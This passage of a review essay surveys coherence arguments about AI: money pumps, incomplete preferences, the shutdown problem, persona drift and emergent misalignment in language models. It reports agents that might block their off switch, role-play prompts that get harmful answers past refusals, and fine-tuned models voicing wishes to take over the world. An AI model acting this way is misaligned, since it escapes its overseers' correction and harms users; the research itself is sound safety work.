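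Barrington shows that this agent breaks Savage's sure-thing principle. Ronnie may not kill, but he may take a 1 percent risk of killing. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is about to fire, pulling the trigger kills Amber, and not pulling it leads to many other deaths. If an empty chamber is next, pulling only frightens her. Ronnie should not pull if he knows the chamber is loaded, because he would be killing her. He should not pull if he knows it is empty, because he would frighten her for nothing. But when he doesn't know, he treats the 1 percent risk of killing her as zero, so he should pull to avoid the possible deaths of the others.

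Coherence arguments suggest that a capable agent will learn to drop such a constraint because the constraint makes it lose value. Barrington answers that this depends on the reward. Suppose a painkiller cures headaches but has a 50 percent chance of killing the patient. Developers can penalize the agent for prescribing it even when it works, because the risk was too high. An agent that abandoned the constraint would then get less reward, so gradient descent pushes the agent to keep it. Barrington's other design has one module that proposes actions and another that vetoes unacceptable risks. The first module gets no reward for vetoed proposals, so it learns to stop making them.

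This seems like a correct reply to the argument from training, because developers decide what lowers the reward. Some utility function still fits the agent's choices, by Shah's construction, but it would not lead the agent to fight for ever more value no matter what it had to give up.

Barrington's argument leaves the other pressures in place. Customers may prefer a competitor's system that prescribes more freely, unless the law forbids such systems. The proposing module also has an incentive to find harmful plans that the vetoing module fails to recognize. Barrington accepts that constrained systems will look for loopholes, so the constraints have to be precise.

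### Opponents who search for the mistake

The estimate of one in a million assumed that situations arise by chance, but after release people create some of them deliberately. The inconsistency survived training because it was rare, but a hostile user who discovers it can trigger it in every conversation. The expected loss per episode with that user then rises from 0.00000005 to 0.05, a millionfold increase.

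Developers can respond by adding the attacks to training. If attacks make up 1 percent of episodes, the inconsistency lowers the average reward by 0.0005, which is 10,000 times the original figure and large enough for gradient descent to correct the inconsistency. Gustafsson could set aside the likelihood of meeting an exploiter because he was asking what rationality requires, but that likelihood may be the most important number for a prediction about trained systems.

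The correction may block only a single money pump, like the trick Grace's commenter described, and the attacker would then look for a different series of trades. Repeated attacks might eventually make it easier for the network to learn one consistent set of trade-offs than a long list of refusals. They might also lead the developers to cap the agent's spending or require a human to approve its purchases, which would limit the losses without making its preferences more coherent.

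An attacker could exploit Barrington's agents by dividing a harmful job into acts that each carry a small risk. If an agent accepts any single act with a 1 percent risk of killing someone, 100 such acts carry about a 63 percent chance of at least one death. Barrington suggests making the agent stricter as the risks it has taken add up, but the agent would have to remember them, which is difficult if the attacker starts a new conversation for each request.

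Many attacks don't involve inconsistent preferences. Someone with a forged invoice can take money from a perfectly coherent agent, because the agent can still be mistaken about what it owes. Fraud of this kind would make agents better at checking documents. How much opponents push agents toward the axioms therefore depends on how often inconsistent preferences are the easiest weakness to exploit.

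## Incomplete preferences and the missing theorem, 2022 to 2024

Attackers push a trained system toward the axioms only if breaking an axiom leaves it open to loss. In the 2023 post *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley argued that an agent can break the completeness axiom and still be safe from every money pump. People in AI safety had for about fifteen years cited theorems that were supposed to rule this out, but Thornley looked them up and concluded that none of them did.

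### What the cited theorems prove

Thornley was attacking the first step of this argument:

1. Theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless some utility function represents it as maximizing expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So some utility function will represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximizing expected utility.

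Shah had objected only to what people inferred from this argument's conclusion. Thornley objects that none of the theorems people cite supports step 1.

| Result | What it assumes | What it concludes | Does it concern dominated strategies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity | Some utility function represents the agent as maximizing expected utility | No |
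| Savage's theorem | Preferences over acts satisfy a similar list, including completeness | Some probabilities and utilities represent the agent in the same way | No |
| Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Preferences over propositions satisfy another such list | Much the same | No |
| Dutch book arguments | The agent bets according to its degrees of belief | A bookmaker can guarantee it a loss if its beliefs break the laws of probability, or if it does not revise them by Bayesian updating | Yes, but only through its beliefs |
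| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief satisfy certain axioms | They have the structure of probabilities | No |
| Wald's complete class theorem | Preferences are complete and transitive | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero | Yes, but it assumes completeness |

Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but an agent with perfectly good probabilities can still have circular preferences.

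The complete class theorem comes closest to what step 1 needs, and Yudkowsky cited it when he wanted a real theorem to support his examples. The theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, which let us write an agent's results as numbers. We can then plot a policy that gives 4 if it rains and 6 if it stays dry as a point on a graph. If no available policy beats it, the point lies on the outer edge of the available ones, and the slope of the edge there gives the probabilities. For instance, if gaining 1 in the rain would mean losing 2 in dry weather, the agent acts as if rain were twice as likely as dry weather. Thornley explained in the comments on his post that without completeness there are no such numbers, so the proof cannot begin.

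In 2007, Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. Thornley replies that Omohundro leaves out completeness and continuity, and mistakes a ban on circular preferences for transitivity. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but cannot compare A with C, has no circular preferences but violates transitivity.

Gustafsson's 2022 book contains a money pump for completeness. Thornley doesn't count it as a theorem, because a money pump is an argument with premises that one can deny. Gustafsson assumes completeness in his arguments for the other three axioms, so they depend on this money pump too.

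### Indifference and gaps

Someone with no preference between two options may be indifferent or may have a preference gap. Thornley distinguishes the two cases by making one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. But someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar comes with the egg. She then has a preference gap, which the completeness axiom forbids. If she has to choose, she may toss a coin, but that doesn't mean she considers the two equally good.

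We can still describe her preferences with numbers, but we need more than one utility function. Nau (2006), in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, removed completeness from a standard list of axioms and showed that a set of expected utilities represents preferences that satisfy the rest. She prefers one thing to another when every function in the set ranks it higher. Suppose one function in her set gives the egg 10 and the album 5, another gives the egg 10 and the album 15, and both add 0.01 for a dollar. Both functions rank the egg with a dollar above the egg alone, so she prefers it, but one ranks the album below both and the other ranks it above both, so she has no preference between the album and either of them.

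### A loss the agent can refuse

Call the egg A, the same egg minus a dollar A-minus, and the album B. The agent prefers A to A-minus and has no preference between B and either of them. It holds A and knows that it will receive two offers:

1. Exchange A for B.
2. If it accepted, exchange B for A-minus.

The agent can accept either offer without going against its preferences. If it accepts both, it has paid a dollar to get its own egg back. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this pump in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book. The agent's preferences do not force the loss, because it can refuse either offer without giving up anything it prefers.

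Gustafsson therefore built a stronger money pump, in which the preferences do force a loss. As Thornley reports it, the argument starts from separability, the principle that past options don't affect whether a choice is rational. When the second offer arrives, the agent can reach only B and A-minus, so taking A-minus is not irrational. Yet accepting both offers is irrational, and an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice, so the mistake must be accepting the first offer. An agent should therefore always keep A rather than move to a choice between B and A-minus. Gustafsson uses this requirement to construct a series of offers that forces a loss on an agent with gaps in its preferences.

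A commenter on Thornley's post found the requirement hard to believe. Suppose a shopper has no preference between apples and bananas. Under the requirement, she should take a banana now rather than wait for a choice between an apple and a slightly worse banana, because she might pick the worse banana. But she could wait and take the apple. This objection seems right only if the shopper controls the later choice, whether she is methodical or careless, and in this example she does.

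### A rule that blocks the pump

Thornley proposes that an agent with gaps in its preferences never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A for B will then keep B when someone offers A-minus, which is worse than A.

Thornley proves that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it reasons backward from the end. Suppose the agent can turn down A to get a choice between B and C. It would do so only if at least one of them was not worse than A. Suppose also that the rule forbids B because B is worse than A. Choosing C would then go against the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B. But in that case C would also be worse than A, by transitivity, and the agent would not have turned down A.

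The original rule sometimes required an agent to refuse a good trade. Suppose an agent turns down $50 in favor of a ticket with a 90 percent chance of paying $100, and the ticket loses. If someone then offers $49 for the worthless ticket, the rule requires the agent to refuse, because $49 is worse than the $50 it turned down. After a commenter described a similar case, Thornley limited the rule to situations in which no uncertainty has resolved since the agent turned down the better option.

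### Petersen's proof

Sami Petersen worked out a more general rule, which he calls Dynamic Strong Maximality, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). An agent following this rule compares whole plans, which specify what to do in every possible situation. It eliminates any plan that is worse than another, and any plan that it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one. From the rest, it picks a plan that none of the others beat at an earlier stage.

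Petersen proves that an agent following the rule never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. The result holds for agents that reconsider their plans at every step, as long as the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterward. For agents that reason backward from the end, it holds even without that condition. He doesn't need full transitivity either, only that the agent has no circle of options, each at least as good as the next, in which it strictly prefers one to the next.

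Another worry, which Petersen calls trammelling, is that following the rule might gradually close the gaps. An agent that has turned down A for B and is then unexpectedly offered A-minus will always keep B, as if it preferred B to A-minus. But if someone offers A again, the agent could still choose either A or B.

Petersen proves limits on trammelling in cases without chance events. If no new options appear, no gap closes. If new ones do appear, we can sort the options into classes so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. The agent may then still choose at least one option from each class, and its choice among these options stays arbitrary. For example, if the options are 100 pieces of fruit divided into apples and bananas, the theorem guarantees that the choice between the best apple and the best banana stays arbitrary. That gap therefore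 cannot close, but the theorem allows nearly all the others to close.

### The quarrel over the title

Several readers thought Thornley's title was wrong. One compared it to claiming that there are no voting impossibility theorems because some voting systems don't satisfy the assumptions of the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem. If a coherence theorem is any proof that agents who follow certain principles have a certain property, then von Neumann and Morgenstern proved one. Thornley doesn't object to this use of the term. He replies that step 1 is still false, and he is right in substance, because step 1 requires a theorem that connects failing to maximize expected utility with losing something.

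The same reader objected that hardly anyone expects advanced AI to satisfy the axioms exactly. An extremely powerful AI might violate them over some tiny matter that never comes up, though it could still lose something if the matter did come up. Thornley claims that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid such a loss in every situation, including those an enemy designs.

Another commenter asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that steers the future, is not a maximizer and is not dominated. He wrote that a rock is not dominated either, but only because it has no preferences. Thornley answered that one can treat a rock as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete, and he pointed again to the agent with A, A-minus and B. That agent is a valid counterexample to step 1, but it gives no reason to expect that real machines will have gaps in their preferences.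 Other readers suggested that machines might have gaps because working out every trade-off takes too much computing, because they pick up gaps from the people they imitate, or because developers train them to fall back on a default action in unfamiliar situations. One reader instead expected an advanced AI to think about an important choice until it found out which option it valued more.

Thornley conceded that there may be reason to expect transitive preferences after all. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but cannot compare A with C. Offered a choice of A or C, it takes C, then pays a cent to exchange C for B and another cent to exchange B for A. It could have had A for nothing. An agent that knew about the later trades would have taken A at the start, but Thornley wrote that he had become less convinced that one should assume such knowledge when predicting advanced AI. His proof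 about the rule relies on the same assumption. In this example the rule would stop the agent from paying, but only by making it keep C even though it prefers B.

### The pizza contract

John Wentworth defended incomplete preferences in 2019, arguing that a market of traders can be impossible to exploit without maximizing any utility function. Nate Soares later changed Wentworth's mind, and in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences gains by committing to fill them.

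They imagine the agent as two people, John and David, who share a pizza and accept a trade only if both want it. These are some of their utilities:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't trade mushroom for pepperoni by way of anchovy.

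A contract would help them both. Suppose they expect ten opportunities to trade mushroom for anchovy and twenty to trade anchovy for pepperoni. John gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability one half. On average, they move from mushroom to anchovy ten times and from anchovy to pepperoni ten times. If we ignore later trades, they eat anchovy as often as before and have ten more pepperoni pizzas in place of mushroom ones, which is worth 10 to each of them.

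Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable whenever an agent prefers one option to another and cannot compare a third with either. Such an agent has an incentive to commit to a more complete ranking, and they sum this up as "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization". They offer the argument as an outline and point out its weaknesses. John and David ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract. This is odd in people, but it could happen if a designer or a training process fixed their preferences beforehand. The two must also agree on which trades are likely to come up.

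Thornley replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that Wentworth and Lorell consider only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a shortsighted veto. He agreed that this veto leads to dominated strategies. An agent without the veto can go from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni without a contract, and Thornley's rule keeps it from going back to mushroom.

So an agent with gaps in its preferences does not have to end up worse off. It is less clear how much an agent that handles its gaps well would differ from a maximizer. A commenter on *there are no coherence theorems* conjectured that such an agent acts as if it picked one of its utility functions at random at the start and then maximized it. Thornley thought this sounded right and said it roughly matched an existing theorem. If the conjecture is right, the agent's behavior from beginning to end would fit a single utility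 function, as Wentworth and Lorell predicted, though without any contract.

A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* similarly objected that Petersen's agent does all its trammelling when it picks a plan. Petersen's post compares the agent to a mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have gone to the water. This is a good defense of the claim that the agent still has a gap in its preferences, but it is less reassuring to someone who needs to redirect the agent partway through its plan.

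### Choices that depend on the past

Thornley's rule can make two agents act differently when they face the same options. Suppose both hold the wedding album, and someone offers each the egg minus a dollar. An agent that gave up the egg for the album must refuse, while one that inherited the album may accept. This difference violates Gustafsson's separability principle.

Thornley points out that a prediction about machines would need a different principle, that advanced agents will in fact ignore options they can no longer reach. He sees little reason to believe this, because an agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself by remembering what it gave up. The history also matters to the agent. If it gave up the egg, accepting the offer would complete a loss, whereas an agent that inherited the album has no such loss to avoid.

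The rule requires memory, and a commenter asked whether an agent might have better uses for it. A chatbot that remembers nothing from earlier conversations could lose its dollar if someone made the two offers in separate conversations.

Other readers argued that as an agent's history grows, its choices will look more and more as if its preferences were complete. Someone in the same discussion conceded in reply that this must happen once the agent has faced a wide enough variety of choices, though that might take a very long time. Petersen's theorem suggests that this conceded too much, at least for the best option in each class.

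### What immunity is worth

Adam Bales, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness works when the aim is to predict behavior. But in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), he rejects the argument that advanced AI will maximize expected utility, partly because the drawbacks of being immune to money pumps may outweigh the benefits.

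The benefits depend on someone being able and willing to run the pump. If an agent has circular preferences about a rare mineral, people who own none of it can't exploit those preferences. People can also exploit a coherent agent by making threats or by understanding the stock market better than it does, just as they can with the forged invoice.

Bales describes three kinds of drawback to making an agent maximize expected utility. Developers could spend the effort of making its preferences consistent on something else, such as improving its financial reasoning. Maximizing expected utility also takes too much computing if the agent describes the world in fine detail. Thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a billion ways, compared with only 1,024 for ten facts. The agent can save computing by using a coarser description, but it then misses details that may matter. Bales does not consider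 this drawback decisive, because an agent could also approximate a maximizer.

The remaining disadvantage he describes arises when an AI helps to train its successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences cannot have all three preferences, and it might be willing to pay to get A instead of C. Since the original AI prefers C to A, it would regard this as paying to make things worse. It therefore has a reason to oppose making the preferences transitive, whereas Omohundro expected an AI to welcome repairs to its preferences.

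Bales also points to successful institutions that can have circular preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. A board of these three that voted by majority would prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even if each member's preferences were transitive. Many company boards vote by majority, even though companies face strong competition. The survival of these boards suggests, but doesn't show, that unprotected circular preferences are harmless, because a board could protect itself with a rule against reopening settled questions, much as Thornley's agent does.

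Bales thinks the drawbacks of complete immunity to exploitation plausibly outweigh the benefits, though he measures neither. He still expects some pressure toward behaving like a maximizer, especially in situations that an AI encounters often or that carry a serious risk of exploitation.

### Gaps and the off switch

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley presents a theorem that formalizes the problem and proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences, so that they remain useful but do not resist being shut down. In the numerical example of Soares and colleagues' model, the agent left the button alone only if shutdown was worth close to 10. Suppose the agent instead has two utility functions, one that values shutdown at 5 and another that values it at 15. Leaving the button alone is then worth 8.5 by one function and 11.5 by the other, while disabling it is worth 9.9 by both.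 The agent prefers neither option, so it also needs a rule against giving up utility to change the chance of a press. Training would have to produce both this gap in its preferences and the rule, and no theorem about preferences can guarantee that. The commenter who objected to Petersen's account of trammelling described how the design might fail even with a stable gap. The agent could settle at the outset on a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then actively prevent its operators from pressing it.

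## Consistency within one persona and across many, from 2022

Thornley's proposed agent has gaps in a single set of preferences. A language model could also depart from the idealized agent by having complete preferences in every conversation but different ones depending on the prompt. To judge whether such a model is coherent, we first have to decide whose preferences we are testing.

### Weights, personas and runs

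We could test for consistency in the weights, which stay the same in every conversation. We could instead test a persona, such as the model's usual assistant or a gambler in a story, or a single run, meaning the text a model produces from one starting prompt, as in one conversation or one attempt at a task. Thousands of runs can use the same weights at once, and one run can contain several personas if the model is writing a play.

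Suppose a model picks apples over pears in one conversation, pears over quinces in another and quinces over apples in a third. The weights have produced a cycle, although no single conversation contains one. If a nutritionist persona made the first choice and a pastry chef persona made the other two, each persona's choices fit an ordinary ranking. People may agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the model is coherent.

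The authors of the money-pump arguments could mostly ignore this distinction, since a person has one body, one memory and usually one bank account.

### A predictor of many characters

In 2022, a researcher who writes as janus argued that a model trained only to predict text is best understood as a simulator. Janus thought such a model produces characters without sharing their aims, much as the laws of physics govern people without sharing theirs. Given a story about a smuggler, the model can work out the smuggler's route and whom to bribe, but it would just as readily continue the story with an arrest.

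Training on prediction does not push these characters toward coherence. If a text describes a man who makes the Allais choices, a model gets a lower loss by predicting those choices than by predicting what an expected-utility maximizer would do. A more capable model might therefore portray muddled people more accurately without making them more coherent.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, similarly recommended describing a chatbot's behavior as role-play. We can then say that the character deceives someone without attributing to the model human characteristics that it lacks. On his web page *Large Language Models*, Shanahan adds that one can think of a model as playing one character or many at once.

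Developers then train the predictor further, mostly on conversations between a user and an assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that this training mainly refines one of the characters the model can already simulate, which they call the Assistant. In their account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. If developers reward a rude answer, the model learns that the Assistant is a character who would give it, and becomes ruder in other contexts too.

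The three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. One of their examples is a warning against taking a model's stated goals at face value. They began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal and let the model finish the sentence. It supplied the goal of making paperclips, a stock aim of dangerous machines in stories about AI. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that Claude's training encouraged this goal. The model probably picked something plausible for an AI character with a secret.

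### A shared map of characters

Researchers have found a good deal in common between a model's internal workings in different roles. They would expect to find little if the model had an entirely separate set of values for each persona.

Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes their method. They collected responses that displayed a trait and responses that did not, and calculated

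v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it.

Adding a multiple of this "persona vector" to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. Marks and colleagues report that the same vector is involved whether a prompt asks for the trait or training has instilled it. Other researchers extracted two vectors for each of five standard personality dimensions and combined traits by doing arithmetic on the vectors. These results fit a single structure with adjustable settings better than a collection of unrelated characters.

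In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped this structure in three models with 27 to 70 billion weights. They used five prompts for each of 275 roles, including consultants, bards and ghosts, and had the models answer 240 questions under each prompt. Between 4 and 19 directions in the activations accounted for 70 percent of the variation among roles. The most important direction was nearly the same in all three models, with roles like consultant and reviewer toward one end and fantastical characters toward the other. The default assistant was close to the consultant end. The main directions were already present before assistant training in the one model they could check.

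Personas on the same map can still have different values. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. When they asked harmful questions directly, they got harmful answers 0.5 to 4.5 percent of the time, compared with 65 to 89 percent when a prompt told the model to play a character likely to comply. The assistant's refusals were therefore largely confined to one region of the map, and a user could move the model out of it.

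Ordinary conversation can move it too. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three target models stayed near the assistant persona in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away when a user described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. The latest user message predicted much of the position of the next reply (R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction), but little of the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message, although each message also depends on the conversation so far.

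Developers may be able to reduce this drift. Lu and colleagues kept the activations from moving too far from the assistant's typical position, which cut harmful responses to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Consistency across contexts could therefore come from engineering, even if nobody exploits a model's inconsistencies.

### Insecure code and bad character

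In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on a small set of 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with insecure code. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this spread of malicious behavior from narrow training "emergent misalignment".

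Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result and also got it with bad advice in eight subjects, including car maintenance and personal finance. They used a tool that breaks activations into features, each of which responds to a particular kind of text. They picked out the ten features, from 2.1 million, that could most strongly increase or reduce the misalignment. The strongest responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

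Their explanation is that the model had learned such characters from its original training text. Making one of them more prominent is an easy way to raise the probability of insecure code, but it also makes the character's other traits more likely to appear. In support, Marks and colleagues cite the finding that training on the same answers does not produce broad misalignment if the user's message explicitly asks for insecure code, because writing bad code on request reveals nothing bad about the writer.

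Here a change learned in one context spread to many others, which shard theory would not predict. This also gives some support to Yudkowsky's view that what a network learns for one purpose carries over to others. But the change that spread was in a character's style and attitudes. Nobody tested whether the model's trade-offs became more consistent, and a model that consistently plays a villain can still have circular preferences.

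The character's traits also did not all shift together. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Strengthening the toxic persona led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found misalignment rates between about 17 and 35 percent across four models, so most answers were not misaligned. Features for role-play, sarcasm and manipulation became more active, and features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active.

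The shift was also easy to undo. When Wang and colleagues gave 120 examples of secure code to the model trained on insecure code, the misalignment almost disappeared, so the model had evidently retained the assistant's earlier character.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, suggest that such training also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and stable. They had four models play 100 personas and rate 30 moral questionnaire items from 0 to 5, ten times each. They scored how closely a persona's repeated answers agreed, with the score halving when the spread of the answers doubled. After the models were trained on insecure code, the score fell by 75 percent on average, which corresponds to a spread four times as wide. In GPT-4o, the highest and lowest answers were at least four points apart for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of persona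 and question, up from none before the training.

Training on secure code also lowered the score, by 60 percent, so most of the instability did not come from the harmful content. There was no detectable loss of general knowledge, and GPT-4o could still look up numbers in a table without error. The questionnaire does not test the axioms, but a persona that rates the same item 5 one time and 1 the next has no settled preference to which the axioms could apply. We therefore cannot assume that a model is locally coherent just because it stays in character.

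### Preferences outside the assistant's lines

Marks and colleagues also looked for signs of the assistant's preferences in text the assistant isn't supposed to write. They wrote a user message that assigned one task to heads and another to tails, and cut it off just before the result of the coin toss. In one version, heads meant a probability problem about dice, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, the model systematically favored the outcome the assistant would prefer. The model without assistant training usually gave each outcome about an even chance.

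A pure predictor would not skew a coin toss in the assistant's favor, so training had changed more than the assistant's own lines. The weights might have acquired preferences like the assistant's, or the assistant's traits might be affecting other text the model writes. The model might also have learned that stories about the assistant tend to turn out in its favor. Marks and colleagues do not think their observations settle the matter.

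They also describe the possibility that a simple mechanism chooses among personas. Suppose developers train a model to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a character who lies. Or it might usually play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever someone mentions those Olympics. Bob's denial is honest and Alice never has to answer questions about the Olympics, but the system still reliably misleads its users.

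A mechanism of this kind could also keep users talking by selecting whichever persona holds their attention, even if no persona has that goal. Testing the personas one at a time would not reveal this goal. Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be simple and its goal to be predictable from the training, and it might fail in unfamiliar situations. They also think that much more training after the prediction stage might produce goals that belong to no persona, since networks have learned to play Go by reinforcement learning alone, without data from human games.

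### A pump between contexts

Suppose a company uses one model in two departments, with a different prompt in each. The model pays $1 to swap B for A in the first department and $1 to swap A for B in the second. Each persona has a consistent preference.

If the departments share their goods and their money, a dealer can exploit the difference. Say the company starts with B and $10.

1. The first persona swaps B for A, leaving the company with A and $9.
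2. The second persona swaps A for B, leaving it with B and $8.

The company has lost $2 and is back where it began. After five rounds it has no money left.

If the two contexts belong to different customers and nothing carries over between them, one customer trades B and $1 for A, and the other trades A and $1 for B. The dealer still earns $2, but each customer has made a trade that their persona prefers, so neither is worse off by their own standards. The dealer exploited the company but not these customers, even though the same weights made the same choices in both cases.

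Whether exploitation arguments apply to the whole model therefore depends on what its contexts share. The pump works only if goods and money carry over between contexts, and a shared memory may help to stop it. If the second persona can read a record of the first trade, it can see that its own trade would undo it. To avoid this, it would still have to give up a trade it prefers, so the company might need to impose a rule. Thornley's rule against taking an option worse than one already turned down would not be enough, because the second persona prefers B to A. The company could also let only one department make trades.

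An attacker who can write to the model can look for prompts that bring out opposite preferences and use them in turn, without waiting for two departments to disagree. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argues that such prompt-dependent valuations also defeat standard truthful auctions, which are designed to make it best for bidders to reveal what an item is worth to them. One such auction gives the item to the highest bidder at the second-highest price. Bidding one's true value is good advice there only if the bidder has a single true value. Suppose a model values a painting at $100 under one prompt and $60 under another, and a rival bids $80. Under the first prompt, the model bids $100 and gets the painting for $80. Under the second, it would regard that purchase as a $20 loss.

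### Whether one persona is enough

One can read this evidence as good news, because many dangerous plans would need later runs to continue what earlier ones started. If a change of prompt can turn a model from a schemer into a helpful consultant, a later run may abandon the plan or report it. On this reading, global incoherence prevents the weights from having a single long-term goal, whatever goals a particular persona has.

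The premise may require consistency only within one persona, though. In Soares and colleagues' model, the agent can disable its off switch in a single decision. One coherent persona that runs for long enough and has access to the switch would be sufficient, even if the same weights would choose differently while playing a pirate. Separate runs also don't always need to communicate to pursue the same things. If they all begin with the same default assistant, they may do so for the same reason that two copies of a chess program favor the same openings.

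The second reading seems correct about what the premise requires, and the evidence of drift is only a weak reply to it. The models Lu and colleagues tested stayed close to the assistant persona during coding, a task developers also give to long-running agents. But the conversations lasted at most 15 turns, and a model can stay close to the assistant persona while its goals change. The case for danger from a single persona requires evidence that the persona's preferences stay fixed over a long run, and none of these studies measured that.

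Some people who doubt that training makes networks coherent suspect that coherence is a property of processes rather than networks. A person becomes more capable by earning money, learning skills or meeting powerful people. These activities do little to reconcile her conflicting desires, and reflecting at length on what she really wants may leave less time for such activities. Similarly, training could make the weights more capable while leaving them a disorganized collection of habits.

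Any process that completes a complicated task, such as building a power station, has to direct thousands of actions toward that result, and it would fail if its goal changed every five minutes. The process might consist of several model runs, a file of notes and a program that checks progress. It could be coherent about the project even if the same weights, given another prompt, would have produced behavior directed at something else.

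This suggestion changes where one would look for a dangerous goal. If the goal comes from the task, the people who assigned the task know roughly what the goal is and can change it for the next run. The process could still resist interruption, because a half-built power station would leave the task unfinished. But if the weights contribute lasting preferences, a new prompt will not remove them. Participants in one online discussion disagreed about which of these describes current models. One held that a model tries to carry out each instruction and gives very little weight to anything else. Another answered that experiments with OpenAI's o3 had been designed to test this explanation, and that following instructions could not account for everything the model did.

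## Whether failures become more random as models improve, from 2023

People who accept the coherence premise expect more capable systems to behave more coherently. In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the reverse, that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and called this the hot mess theory. In 2026 he and several colleagues published measurements of how language models fail, and critics replied that the measurements could not support the conclusions.

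### Ranking ants, companies and models

Sohl-Dickstein first tested the idea with a survey, described in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023). He recruited 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them compiled a list of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. None of them knew his hypothesis.

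The six people who ranked coherence considered one question, worded three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behavior, how well the behavior fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". The entities that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by the other group, among living creatures, institutions and models alike. Sohl-Dickstein called the result suggestive but not definitive. He took it as a sign that a superhuman AI is unlikely to pursue a misaligned goal single-mindedly, and that its failures would look more like industrial accidents.

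The three wordings describe different properties. Under the first two, a thermostat counts as more coherent than a company like Google, because the thermostat has one goal that is easy to state and Google has many. The third is about whether an entity's parts work against each other. A woman who raises children, runs a bakery and plays chess has no single goal, but she isn't undermining herself the way a man does when he makes the same resolution every January and drops it every February. The people ranking coherence disagreed widely, and Sohl-Dickstein suspected that they had understood the question differently.

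Commenters on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* found further problems. An oak tree in a box would never learn to pull a lever for water, but it may seem more coherent than a rat because its behavior is simpler to describe. Only two of the five people ranking intelligence put GPT-3 above an oak tree. The list of institutions may also have produced a correlation by itself. People tend to think of institutions that are clever or well organized, and leaving out those that are neither can make the two qualities look opposed even if they are unrelated.

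Even a correct ranking would not show how dangerous a less coherent system is. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its raw capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. An entity with a capability of 10 that applies 80 percent of it coherently scores 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies 30 percent scores 30. Humans may well be less coherent than amoebas, but they can still kill them, for example by pouring bleach down a drain.

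### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

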